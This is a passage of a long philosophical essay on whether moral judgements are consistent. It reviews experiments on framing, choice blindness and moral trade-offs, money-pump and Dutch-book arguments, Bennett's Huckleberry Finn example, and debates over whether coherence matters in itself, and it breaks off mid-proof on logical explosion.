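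The same people also answered a question that was worded in two ways. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Program B was far more popular when the options mentioned deaths. Among philosophers, 79% chose it in that version, compared with 32% in the version that mentioned lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

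The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect by considering how they would respond to other versions of each case or other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants did, but order and wording affected their judgements just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or expertise on these problems, were no less affected.

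The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the two wordings may mean different things to people, who may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will. The safe option is then better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that each participant then read a similar problem with the opposite wording. If Mandel were right, the wording should have had as large an effect in the second problem, but the effect was smaller, with answers closer to an even split. Experts should also have realised that the numbers were exact.

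These experiments compare different groups of people, which limits what they reveal about any one person. The researchers assigned wordings at random, so the two groups of philosophers would probably have answered alike if they had read the same wording. If so, the gap of 47 percentage points means that at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently under the other wording. The figure could be as high as 89%, because some people may have switched in the opposite direction from most, cancelling out others. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers also need to give both versions to the same people. They did so for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthened the evidence.

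An order effect can even come from trying to be consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that people who read Switch second tend to match their rating to the one they have just given. Someone who has condemned pushing the hiker sees that Switch also involves one death to save five, and gives it the same rating. Her two answers are consistent, and so are those of someone who reads Switch first, approves, and then finds a difference between the cases. But if each would have given the other's answers in the other order, neither has a settled view of whether the difference matters.

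### Defending the opposite view

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse some of people's answers to a moral survey. They asked people in a park in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9, on a survey attached to a clipboard. About half of the 160 volunteers got general principles, and the others got issues then in the Swedish news. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper with the original statements stayed stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a new set underneath. For example, someone who had agreed that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now found her rating beside the statement that they ought to be permitted to do it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

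Participants corrected a reversal, or claimed afterwards that something had felt wrong, in just under half of cases. Those who noticed usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued for one so clearly that three independent raters, who did not know the original rating, all agreed on which side they were on. Missed reversals moved participants' opinions by 4.4 points on average. Even when the original rating was 1 or 9, the strongest possible, people missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing, though politically active people more often noticed changes to statements about current issues. Participants missed reversals of general principles at least as often as reversals of topical statements.

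Psychologists call this choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that others have replicated it in various domains. Some participants may have noticed but been too embarrassed to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that their opinions would not be judged, and by giving them increasingly strong hints when questioning them afterwards. They also point out that it is easy to admit to ticking the wrong box.

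Hall and colleagues argue against concluding that these people had no real opinions, because it would mean that half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that the participants may have been flexible, which could be sensible on an issue as complicated as the conflict between Israel and Hamas. An able person can usually think of arguments on both sides of such an issue, and she has every reason to trust her own pen mark as a record of which side she is on. So the experiment does not establish that anyone believed both a statement and its opposite. It is evidence that people often cannot recall which side they took a few minutes ago, and that being able to give reasons doesn't make them notice when they have changed sides. Someone who looks for conflicts among her values by asking whether she can defend each one may therefore miss many.

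### Comparing wrongs of different kinds

Juries usually consider one case at a time. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) tested whether people still think the awards they make this way are right when they compare two cases. The 1,035 participants, all eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas, considered punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. In a physical injury case, a childproof safety cap had failed and a child needed a hospital stay. In a financial harm case, a company had sold repainted cars as new. Each participant judged one case alone, then compared it with a case of the other kind and judged that one too. Some set an amount in dollars, and the others rated how severe the punishment should be.

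The median award for physical injuries was $1 million when people judged the injuries alone, and $2.25 million when they compared them with financial harm. Awards for financial harm did not change significantly. Severity ratings followed the same pattern, as did a parallel test of how much people would give to public causes. In that test, people would give more to address threats to human health when they compared those threats with threats to the environment.

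Sunstein and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a thing against others of its kind. An eagle seems large and a cabin seems small, though no one thinks the eagle is larger than the cabin. This does no harm with words like "large", because everyone adjusts their meaning to the kind of thing being described. But jurors set penalties in dollars, which are worth the same in every case. A juror who compares a fraud with other frauds, and an injury with other injuries, can therefore give the larger penalty to the wrong she herself considers less serious.

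Judgements within a single category seem more orderly. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Texans assessed personal injury cases, and on average men and women, rich and poor, and white, Hispanic and African-American respondents ranked them in much the same way. This agreement between groups doesn't prove that each individual was consistent. The experiment with 1,035 people included only pairs from different categories, so we can't tell from it how much awards would have changed if people had compared two injuries. But just seeing a second case can't fully explain the changes, because awards rose for one kind of harm and not for the other.

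Dollar awards have an additional problem, because people who agree on how severely to punish someone have no shared idea of how many dollars that amounts to. Mock juries considering the same case sometimes chose awards that differed by a factor of 100. These differences are between juries, so they don't show that any individual juror was inconsistent.

*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants in total. Even when two acts involved the same kind of harm, which one people judged more moral could depend on whether they judged the acts separately or together, and on the form of the question.

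### Consistent trade-offs

The best evidence for consistency comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that country A is certain to win. If A bombs civilians in country B, B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. Participants said how many civilians it felt right to sacrifice in each of 21 scenarios, which differed in how many soldiers were at risk and how many each civilian death would save. They then answered all 21 again with the story changed so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

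The researchers checked whether the answers satisfied a rule from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If you choose one option when another is available, you reveal that you find the first at least as right as the second. If you could also have chosen an option with more of one good than the second option and no less of the other good, you reveal that you find the first strictly more right. Answers violate GARP if they reveal, directly or through a chain of choices, that x is at least as right as y, but one of them also reveals that y is strictly more right than x.

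Two of the scenarios are enough to show that it does not hold. In each, two million civilians are at risk. The table lists civilians spared and soldiers saved, in millions.

| Choice | 4 million soldiers at risk | 7 million soldiers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice no civilians | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Sacrifice 1 million | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Sacrifice 2 million | 0 and 4 | 0 and 7 |

Suppose a participant sacrifices one million civilians to save two million soldiers in the first scenario, but refuses to sacrifice them to save three million in the second. Her first choice implies that "1 and 2" is at least as right as "2 and 0", which was also available. In the second scenario she chooses "2 and 0" over "1 and 3". But "1 and 3" is better than "1 and 2", because it saves another million soldiers and spares just as many civilians. So her second choice implies that "2 and 0" is strictly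 more right than "1 and 2", which contradicts her first choice and violates the axiom.

With 21 scenarios there are many such traps, and a person can commit up to 152 violations. Guzmán and colleagues compared the participants with several kinds of simulated agent. These are the results for the version in which the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts:

| Who chose | No violations | Median violations |
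|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who made any compromise | 59% | 0 |
| Agents choosing at random | about 0% | 61 |
| Agents with the participants' average response to the numbers, but otherwise random | about 0% | 45 |
| Consistent agents who make one random mistake | 39% | 1 |

The second row is more informative, because someone who spares every civilian in all 21 scenarios, or none in any, cannot violate the axiom. In at least one of the two versions, 71% of people chose at least one option between sparing every civilian and sparing none, and most of them were still perfectly consistent in each version. People's judgements also changed sensibly with the story. On average, they gave civilians' lives more weight than soldiers' when the soldiers had volunteered, and about equal weight when the civilians had supported the war.

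Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has an unconscious system for weighing moral values against each other. They offer this as an alternative to the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that such dilemmas create a conflict between an emotional prohibition and reasoning about consequences. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that his theory cannot explain compromises as consistent as these. The finding that people's choices were consistent does not depend on which side is right about the mechanism.

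A simple habit can also produce this consistency, so it is unclear how much the consistency proves. Someone who always sacrificed half the civilians at risk would never violate GARP if the researchers had not rounded the options to whole millions, because that choice always maximizes the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. This is a counterexample to Guzmán and colleagues' claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect the axiom. However, the habit does not explain participants' average choices, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

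The test also depends on whether one describes the options by survivors or by deaths. The participant in the example contradicts herself only if the options are compared by survivors. Described by deaths, her choices show that she prefers losing one million civilians and two million soldiers to losing four million soldiers. She also prefers losing seven million soldiers to losing one million civilians and four million soldiers. These preferences are strange, but they concern four different outcomes, so they do not form a cycle.

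Finally, the task makes consistency about as easy as a moral problem can. It involves two kinds of lives and exact numbers in a fixed format, and the session took about 15 minutes. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) makes the related point that real moral decisions seldom come with such explicit trade-offs.

### Where the conflicts are

People seem to be good at making a judgement consistent with whatever they are attending to, and much worse at making it consistent with judgements they made at another time or about another kind of case. This explains much of the apparent conflict between these results. The war scenarios kept the same two quantities in view throughout. Philosophers who had just judged one trolley case tended to make their next judgement consistent with it. Even the people in the park gave arguments that matched the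 answer on the page, though these contradicted their earlier answer, which they could no longer see. The Texans raised their awards for injuries once they could compare the injuries with a fraud.

Sunstein and colleagues expected something like this. They wrote that people usually avoid contradicting themselves within one setting, but find it harder to stay consistent with their past judgements. People find it hardest, they wrote, to stay consistent with the answer they would have given to a different question, or to the same question worded differently.

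Moral principles are especially prone to inconsistency, because a person can accept one without thinking of the cases it covers. After the other questions, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked their participants about the doctrine of double effect. In the version they used, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. The death is a means in Push and Drop, and a side effect in Switch. Among philosophers who had read Push or Drop first, 62% accepted the doctrine, although about 53% had rated their two cases equally bad. These figures add up to 115%, so at least about 15% must have done both. Some of them may have been consistent, since a seven-point scale can hide a small difference and other features of the cases might cancel it out. The rest accepted a principle that conflicted with a judgement they had made a few minutes before.

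The principles people accept can also depend on the cases they have read. In 2012, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading the trolley cases in one order and 46% after reading them in the other. This effect did not appear again in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, but answers to another question that year seemed to depend on the cases read. When asked about harming one person to help several, 32% of philosophers who had read Drop said that it was better to do the harm face to face, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

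None of these experiments varied only how far apart two judgements were, so the pattern is inferred from studies that differ in many other ways. They also didn't count how many people hold a whole set of judgements like the one about the drowning child. But that set has the features that seem to make conflicts likely, because it combines a general principle about distance with two cases that people normally meet years apart, one beside a pond and the other in a letter asking for money.

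## What consistency is worth

Someone who encounters the pond case and the appeal letter case years apart may hold contradictory judgements all her life without noticing any harm. What would she gain by removing the contradiction? Decision theorists answer this question for a different kind of inconsistency by arguing that a person with cyclic preferences will pay for things she already has.

### The money pump

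The donor described earlier prefers a clinic (A) to a school (B), the school to an orchestra (C), and the orchestra to the clinic. She has pledged a gift to A, and a broker offers to redirect it for a fee of £1 each time. Each of her preferences is strong enough that she would pay the fee to satisfy it.

| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (clinic) | C (orchestra) | £1 |
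| 2 | C (orchestra) | B (school) | £2 |
| 3 | B (school) | A (clinic) | £3 |

Her gift now goes to the clinic, as it did at the start, and she has lost £3. Her preferences have not changed, so she would accept the first offer again. In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version of this argument, in which a professor chooses between three posts.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the argument in detail. The size of the loss does not matter to him. He argues that if a person's preferences lead her to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free, those preferences are irrational. His case against cycles rests on these main premises:

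- If someone prefers one thing to another, she would give up at least some small amount to get it.
- At each choice, only the options still open to her matter, and not what she planned or turned down earlier.
- She predicts her own later choices and takes them into account.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free.
- If certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

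A donor with foresight can avoid being exploited by the broker in the table. She can see that if she reaches the third offer, she will accept it and end up with the clinic, £3 poorer. She would rather keep the orchestra at a cost of £1, so she would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer and pays £1 for the orchestra, which she prefers to the clinic.

Gustafsson accepts this objection to the usual version and changes the order of the offers. Suppose the broker first asks for £1 to go away and leave the gift with the clinic. If the donor refuses, he will offer to move the gift to the school for free. If she refuses that too, he will offer to move it to the orchestra for free, and then he will leave. She knows all this in advance. At the last offer she would take the orchestra, since she prefers it to the clinic. At the middle offer she would therefore be choosing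 between the school and the orchestra, and would take the school. So at the start she is choosing between the clinic less £1 and the school. She prefers the clinic, even less £1, and pays. She could have kept the gift with the clinic for free by refusing all three offers, but she pays because she foresees that she would accept the second.

The donor could also avoid exploitation by deciding at the start to refuse everything the broker offers, and sticking to that plan. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* discusses the objection that someone who knows a trader wants to exploit her can refuse a trade, even if she would rather accept it when considering it alone. She would be rejecting the premise that only the remaining options matter.

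Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes, the planner prefers the orchestra and can have it for nothing. If she refuses only because of her plan, she acts against her current preference. If making the plan has changed her preferences, so that she now wants the clinic more, she has escaped because her preferences no longer form a cycle. She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the reasons for making the plan no longer apply once she has made the earlier choices.

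This last reply is less convincing in ethics than in shopping. If the donor has told the clinic's staff to expect her money, most people would think this affects what she ought to do now. Gustafsson could answer that "the clinic, with my word kept" is a different outcome from "the clinic", and that the donor should rank outcomes that include everything she cares about. But if she ranks them this way, her ranking may contain no cycle.

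She might also keep her cyclic preferences but refuse to pay anything to act on them. According to Gustafsson, if she prefers the orchestra, she must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some amount, perhaps a penny, that she would give up for it. She could also give up something else she cares about instead of money. If she would give up nothing to move her gift, she hardly seems to have a preference about where it goes.

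Few donors meet such a broker. Gustafsson regards this as irrelevant, because whether a person is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet. He adds that his argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. This protects him from the objection, but it means that a person with little time learns only that her preferences have a fault, not whether correcting it is worth an hour of her life. That depends on how much she loses through the cycle, and she could lose something even without a broker. If the trustees of a foundation moved its funds from the clinic to the orchestra, then to the school and back to the clinic, they would pay to close one programme and open another each time.

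### Gaps are harder to exploit

The argument is weaker against a donor whose ranking has gaps. Suppose she has no view about whether the clinic or the school is better, even if choosing one of them would lose her £1. The broker offers to swap the clinic for the school, and then the school for the clinic less £1. She could accept both offers without acting against any preference, and she would have paid £1 to get back the clinic. But she could also refuse the second offer, so the broker might gain nothing.

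The donor can also protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, as Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*. She has turned down the clinic at full value, so under this rule she may not now take the clinic less £1. Gustafsson objects that it is hard to see what would be irrational about breaking such a rule, since at the last offer the donor has no preference against doing so. But she can follow the rule even if breaking it would not be irrational, and then she will never pay for what she already had.

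Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent risks choosing a strategy worse than another available one if we can't represent the agent as maximising expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). His main target is the claim, which he finds in writing on AI safety, that such theorems exist. One reader replied that he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term should cover any theorem showing that an agent who avoids a particular way of harming its own interests has a particular kind of coherence. Their disagreement is largely about what to call a coherence theorem. Under either definition, the donor with a gap is a problem for the claim that Thornley rejects, because she can avoid exploitation without ranking everything.

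### Mistakes, like cases and excuses

A money pump does not directly threaten someone who accepts all four statements about the drowning child, because she is not trading anything. The simplest argument for removing her inconsistency is that at least one of the statements is false. Anyone who wants to be right about morality has a reason to find out which.

But this does not mean she should make her views consistent in any way she can. Suppose exactly one of the four statements is false and she drops one at random. Her remaining views will be consistent, but three times out of four she will have dropped a truth and kept the falsehood. Some sensible people may never become consistent. In 1965, the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain some errors. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems wiser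 than an author who claims to have made no mistakes. The same could be said of someone who stands by each of her moral judgements but is sure that some are wrong.

A different argument concerns fairness. If someone treats two people in the same situation differently, at least one of them seems to have a complaint. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes an experiment in which 27 professional jurists, including judges and law professors, and 127 advanced law students read realistic files from rape cases. Some read about the accuracy of the DNA test as probabilities. Others read equivalent information as frequencies, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match the sample without being its source. Among the professionals, 45% found the defendant guilty when they read probabilities, compared with 32% when they read frequencies. For students, the figures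 were 55% and 33%. A defendant's chance of conviction could therefore depend on how an expert witness phrased the evidence.

Courts could correct this unfairness by using one format in every trial, as Arkes and colleagues recommend. They prefer frequencies because the jurists who read them were also much better at working out the probability that the defendant was the source of the DNA. A court that always used the more misleading format would treat defendants equally but convict more of them on a misunderstanding. Treating like cases alike is fair, but it does not guarantee that anyone is treated well. It is also of little use until people agree on which cases are alike, which is often what they disagree about.

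Inconsistency can also make it easier to find excuses. A woman might criticise a rich acquaintance for ignoring a famine appeal, on the principle that distance makes no moral difference, then decide that giving is optional when the same appeal reaches her. She sincerely holds both values, so she need not feel that she has cheated. If she made her values consistent, she would have to excuse him or send the money. But she could still make self-serving choices with consistent values. A vague principle such as "give what you reasonably can" would leave her almost as free without contradicting her other values, and a thorough egoist is consistent and needs no excuse for giving nothing.

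### Evidence on the costs

Psychologists and economists have recorded thousands of examples of inconsistency, so they should have noticed if it did people much harm. Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence of such harm and found 107 articles related to money pumps and cyclic choices. None described a real person who was repeatedly exploited in this way.

They found slightly more evidence about preference reversals, in which people's choices disagree with the prices they set. Suppose ticket A offers a good chance of a small prize, and ticket B a small chance of a large one. A woman says she would choose A over B, but she would want $3 to sell A and $5 to sell B. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3. She then has no ticket and is $2 poorer. Of the 1,036 articles their search returned, only four reported experiments testing whether people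 lost anything through such reversals.

In these four experiments, people mostly learned to avoid the losses. In one, the rate of preference reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds of this kind of trading, and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, a group with no limit on the number of trades went from 55 reversals to one after three trades. In a third, all but two of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. In the fourth, reversals did not become rarer, but their average cost fell by 39%.

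Searches on other kinds of inconsistency found even less. The only evidence on the effects of wording came from studies of negotiation, and it was indirect, in that students' grades in some business classes could depend on how many deals they made. Arkes and colleagues also wrote to about 1,000 researchers through a mailing list, asking for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. It was an experiment in which people bet as if two things were more likely to happen together than one of them alone, but the bets were hypothetical.

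In some studies, consistent people did no better than inconsistent ones, or did worse. In one experiment, more than 800 people worked through 72 problems, and those whose choices were inconsistent over time or violated expected utility theory earned more on average than the others. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 male academics, almost all economists, to estimate how common prostate cancer is and how reliable the PSA test used to screen for it is. They then checked whether each man's estimates were consistent with each other and whether they matched the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

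Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm is not evidence that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to need testing, or failed to publish studies that found nothing. The trading experiments also support both sides, since people lost money through inconsistent preferences but changed their behaviour because of it. None of these findings affect Gustafsson's argument, because he makes no claim about how often cyclic preferences do harm.

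Hardly any of this evidence concerns morality. The participants priced lottery tickets, negotiated in classrooms and estimated medical risks, and researchers measured what the participants themselves gained or lost. When a person's moral values are inconsistent, the harm often falls on somebody else. If the woman with the famine appeal was wrong to keep her money, her mistake left her richer and would count as a success in a study of her finances. She is also unlikely to learn as quickly as the people in the trading experiments, because they could see their money disappearing and no one will tell her which child hers would have saved.

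Arkes and colleagues also argue that good behaviour can require inconsistency. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken the same apple if there had been another beside it. Under a common rule of consistent choice, the extra apple should not make a difference. They also describe a calculation about an animal that must find food and avoid predators in winter. Over a wide range of energy reserves, its chances are best if it chooses feeding place B over A, C over B, and A over C.

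Both examples depend on leaving something out of the description. The guest cares about not taking the last apple, so taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. The animal's best choice depends on what food it can expect to find later. If C will still be available tomorrow, the animal can feed somewhere safer today. Once the options are described in full, neither the guest's choices nor the animal's form a cycle or contradict each other. Gustafsson would allow these finer descriptions only where it is rational to care about the difference, because otherwise anyone could explain away any inconsistency. So the examples show that an observer can easily mistake sensible behaviour for inconsistency, but not that real inconsistency is useful.

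Arkes and colleagues make a stronger point with an example about HIV. Someone who is 99% sure that the virus does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, has consistent beliefs. Someone who is 99.9% sure that it does, and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't, has inconsistent beliefs because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but would still make far better decisions about treatment. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the first person's and delayed providing antiretroviral drugs, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

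### Becoming more consistent and getting worse

Moral values can be consistent and still terrible, so removing a contradiction can make them worse. For example, someone might let the child in the pond drown for the sake of consistency.

The best-known discussion of this danger, *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974), examines an episode from Mark Twain's novel. Huck is helping his friend Jim, a slave, escape down the Mississippi. Huck grew up in Missouri among people who treated slaves as property, and he has never questioned this. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he believes he is helping to take what belongs to Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men looking for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to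 tell the truth but cannot bring himself to, so he says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has been weak and done wrong.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Huck has principles about property and gratitude, and he draws the right conclusions from them. His only motive for not turning Jim in is his feeling for him. Bennett calls such feelings "sympathy" and insists that they are not moral judgements. Strictly speaking, Huck's moral judgements are consistent with each other, and he fails to act on them. But a value system also includes preferences between outcomes, and when he decides, Huck wants Jim to stay free, which is wrong by every principle he knows. If he had removed this conflict by hardening himself against Jim, he would have been more consistent, and Jim would have gone back to slavery.

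Bennett compares Huck with two men whose sympathies did not prevail. Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Nazi murder of the Jews, told his officers to keep their human feelings but carry out the killings anyway. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this inner conflict. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, taught that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saved will rejoice to see it. He seems to have felt no conflict. Edwards would rank first of the three for consistency between feelings and principles, but Bennett judges his morality to be even worse than Himmler's, though Edwards tortured nobody.

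Feelings should not always override principles. Bennett describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she acted on her sympathy, she would keep the child in her arms, which might well be wrong. Bennett also thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw terrible things should not have let them turn him into a pacifist. Principles can protect people from acting badly when they are angry, depressed or not feeling much. Bennett recommends that people check their principles against their sympathies and remain willing to revise those principles. Huck never considers doing this, and decides instead that morality is too much trouble and that he will do whatever comes handiest in future.

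*Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), an early reply, points out an awkward consequence of Bennett's contrast: when sympathy defeats morality, irrationality has defeated reason, even if the result is good. The contrast may be too sharp. Bennett himself says that experience can make a principle impossible to hold, giving the example of the poet Wilfred Owen, whose time in the trenches turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. We can learn about a principle by seeing what it leads to, and what we feel when we see it may be part of how we learn.

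A more serious objection is that sympathies can be as corrupt as principles. In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that Bennett chose a poor example, because Huck's feelings are already shaped by the values of a slave-owning society. When Jim says that he will have his children stolen out of slavery if he must, Huck feels sorry for their owner but not for the children. Near the end of the novel, Jim is locked in a cabin, and Huck helps Tom Sawyer turn the rescue into an adventure game. They hide a piece of candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, which bite him, but Huck shows no concern. Clarke concludes that we need deliberate moral thought to overcome bad assumptions.

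Clarke also notices that Huck has better principles than Bennett acknowledges. Huck strongly disapproves of selling slaves in a way that breaks up families. If he had followed that thought further, he might have seen Jim's plan for his children differently, and consistency would have improved his judgement. So comparing parts of a value system can help, but only if some part is sound enough to expose what is wrong with the rest. A person who settles every conflict in favour of whatever most of her principles support will do well if most of them are good, but Huck would have returned Jim to Miss Watson if he had followed this rule.

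### Moving closer to coherence

Philosophers have proved that a move towards consistency brings an improvement in one setting, which concerns degrees of belief. They call these credences and express them as probabilities. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. If they don't, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who holds them but together guarantee that she loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how philosophers argue from this guaranteed loss to the conclusion that people's credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

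A limited agent cannot always have coherent credences, so it matters whether becoming more coherent is any better than staying as she is. In work published in 2017 and 2018, Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that it can be. From any incoherent set of credences, she can move towards coherence in a way that makes her credences more accurate at every step, however the facts turn out. The same steps reduce the amount that a bookmaker can be sure of winning from her.

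Suppose again that someone is 90% sure of each of the four drowning-child statements. The nearest coherent credences are 75% for each, and 82.5% is halfway there. The inaccuracy score is the sum of the four squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better.

| Number of false statements | 90% sure of each | 82.5% sure of each | 75% sure of each |
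|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Two | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| Three | 2.44 | 2.07 | 1.75 |
| Four | 3.24 | 2.72 | 2.25 |

She becomes more accurate with each step, whichever statements are false. Her possible betting losses shrink too. When she is 90% confident in each statement, she would pay 90p for a ticket worth £1 if that statement is true. Tickets for all four statements would cost her £3.60, but at most three can win, so she would be certain to lose at least 60p. Halfway to coherence, the guaranteed loss falls to 30p, and at 75% no loss is certain. Nobody could settle a bet on a moral question, so the bets only illustrate how badly her credences fit together.

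The gain is guaranteed only if she becomes less sure of all four statements. She could also make her credences coherent by staying 90% sure of three and dropping her credence in the other to zero. Suppose exactly one of the four is false. If she drops that one, her score improves from 0.84 to 0.03, but if she drops a true one, it worsens to 1.83. People who resolve a moral conflict by simply giving up one of their views take the same kind of risk.

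She also will not necessarily act any better. A boy in Huck's position might be 90% sure that he ought to hand Jim over, and 40% sure that he ought not to. The nearest coherent credences are 75% and 25%. Adopting them will make him more accurate, even if handing Jim over is wrong, but he will still think it three times as likely to be right as wrong. The gain is relative to his own earlier credences, and may be small. So De Bona and Staffel's result is compatible with the study of PSA tests, because an economist can make his own beliefs more accurate by making them more coherent and still be further from the truth than a less coherent colleague.

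How incoherent someone is depends on how we measure it. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares measures based on the coherent parts of an incoherent set, the size of the betting loss, and the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Staffel favours one measure of betting loss and a matching measure of distance. Konek argues in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that her explanation of why it is good to be less incoherent needs a small adjustment.

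These results do not obviously extend to the rest of a value system. A rule such as "never lie" is not a probability, and there may be no halfway point between following it and breaking it. There is also no agreed way to say which consistent set of preferences is closest to a cyclic one. Even for credences, a person has to know that hers are incoherent before she can work out which way to move them. Checking four statements takes a little arithmetic, but no limited agent can finish checking thousands of beliefs.

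### Whether coherence matters in itself

Coherence may bring accuracy and protection from bad bets. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any reason to be coherent apart from these benefits.

Niko Kolodny argued in papers of 2005 and 2007 that there may be no reason to be consistent for its own sake. Suppose a man believes that a relief fund saves lives and also believes that it does not. His evidence cannot support both beliefs, so it already gives him sufficient reason to give up at least one. If he believed only what his evidence supported, his beliefs would be coherent without any further effort. Kolodny finds it hard to see why coherence should matter in its own right, as friendship and knowledge do. His view fits the case of Huck, whose principle was wrong because it treated people as property and would have been just as wrong if he had felt nothing for Jim.

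Alex Worsnip, who defended the opposite view in a 2021 book, thinks that a person can respond well to her evidence and still be incoherent. Suppose a woman follows a sound argument to the conclusion that she must give to famine relief. A friend she has good reason to trust then tells her, mistakenly, that the argument is worthless. Her evidence may now support both the conclusion, because the argument is sound, and the claim that she has no good evidence for it. If she believes both, she believes she must give while also believing she has no good evidence that she must. Each belief fits her evidence, but something seems wrong with holding them together. One could reply that the friend's testimony also weakens her evidence for the conclusion, so her evidence never supported both beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether such testimony always has this effect.

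Intentions provide another example. A donor with £100 may have equally good reasons to give all of it to either of two charities. If she intends to give it all to one and also intends to give it all to the other, each intention is reasonable alone, and the fault lies in having both. A follower of Kolodny can answer that she has an ordinary practical reason to drop one intention, because she will otherwise waste effort on a gift she cannot make. But this reply makes the fault depend on the waste, and the donor would seem confused even if her plans took no effort.

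Worsnip counts a set of attitudes as incoherent when it is in the nature of those attitudes that anyone who saw clearly that she held them all would tend to give one up. He suggests that incoherence matters because it gives us reasons to set aside incoherent combinations when deciding what to believe or intend, and to choose among the rest. This could save a limited agent some effort, provided she can recognise which combinations are incoherent.

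Someone who has just noticed the conflict between the pond and the famine appeal would do much the same thing next under either view. Kolodny would have her examine the reasons for each of the four statements. Worsnip could agree that those reasons should decide which one she gives up, and would add that she should not consider keeping all four, however convincing each seems. Neither view gives her a reason to drop her judgement about the famine appeal rather than the one about the child in the pond.

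## Reasoning from contradictory principles

Someone who holds the drowning-child set still has to reason about other things, such as whether an awkward promise still binds her, until she decides which of the four statements to give up. Most people manage this without trouble. Classical logic, the system that most textbooks teach, would make it hopeless, because a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this rule explosion.

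### Explosion

Statements (a), (c) and (d) imply that declining to help the distant child is not permissible, while according to (b) it is. From these she can prove anything she likes:

1. Declining is permissible.
2. Declining is not permissible.
3. Declining is permissible, or everyone ought to break their promises. (This follows from line 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
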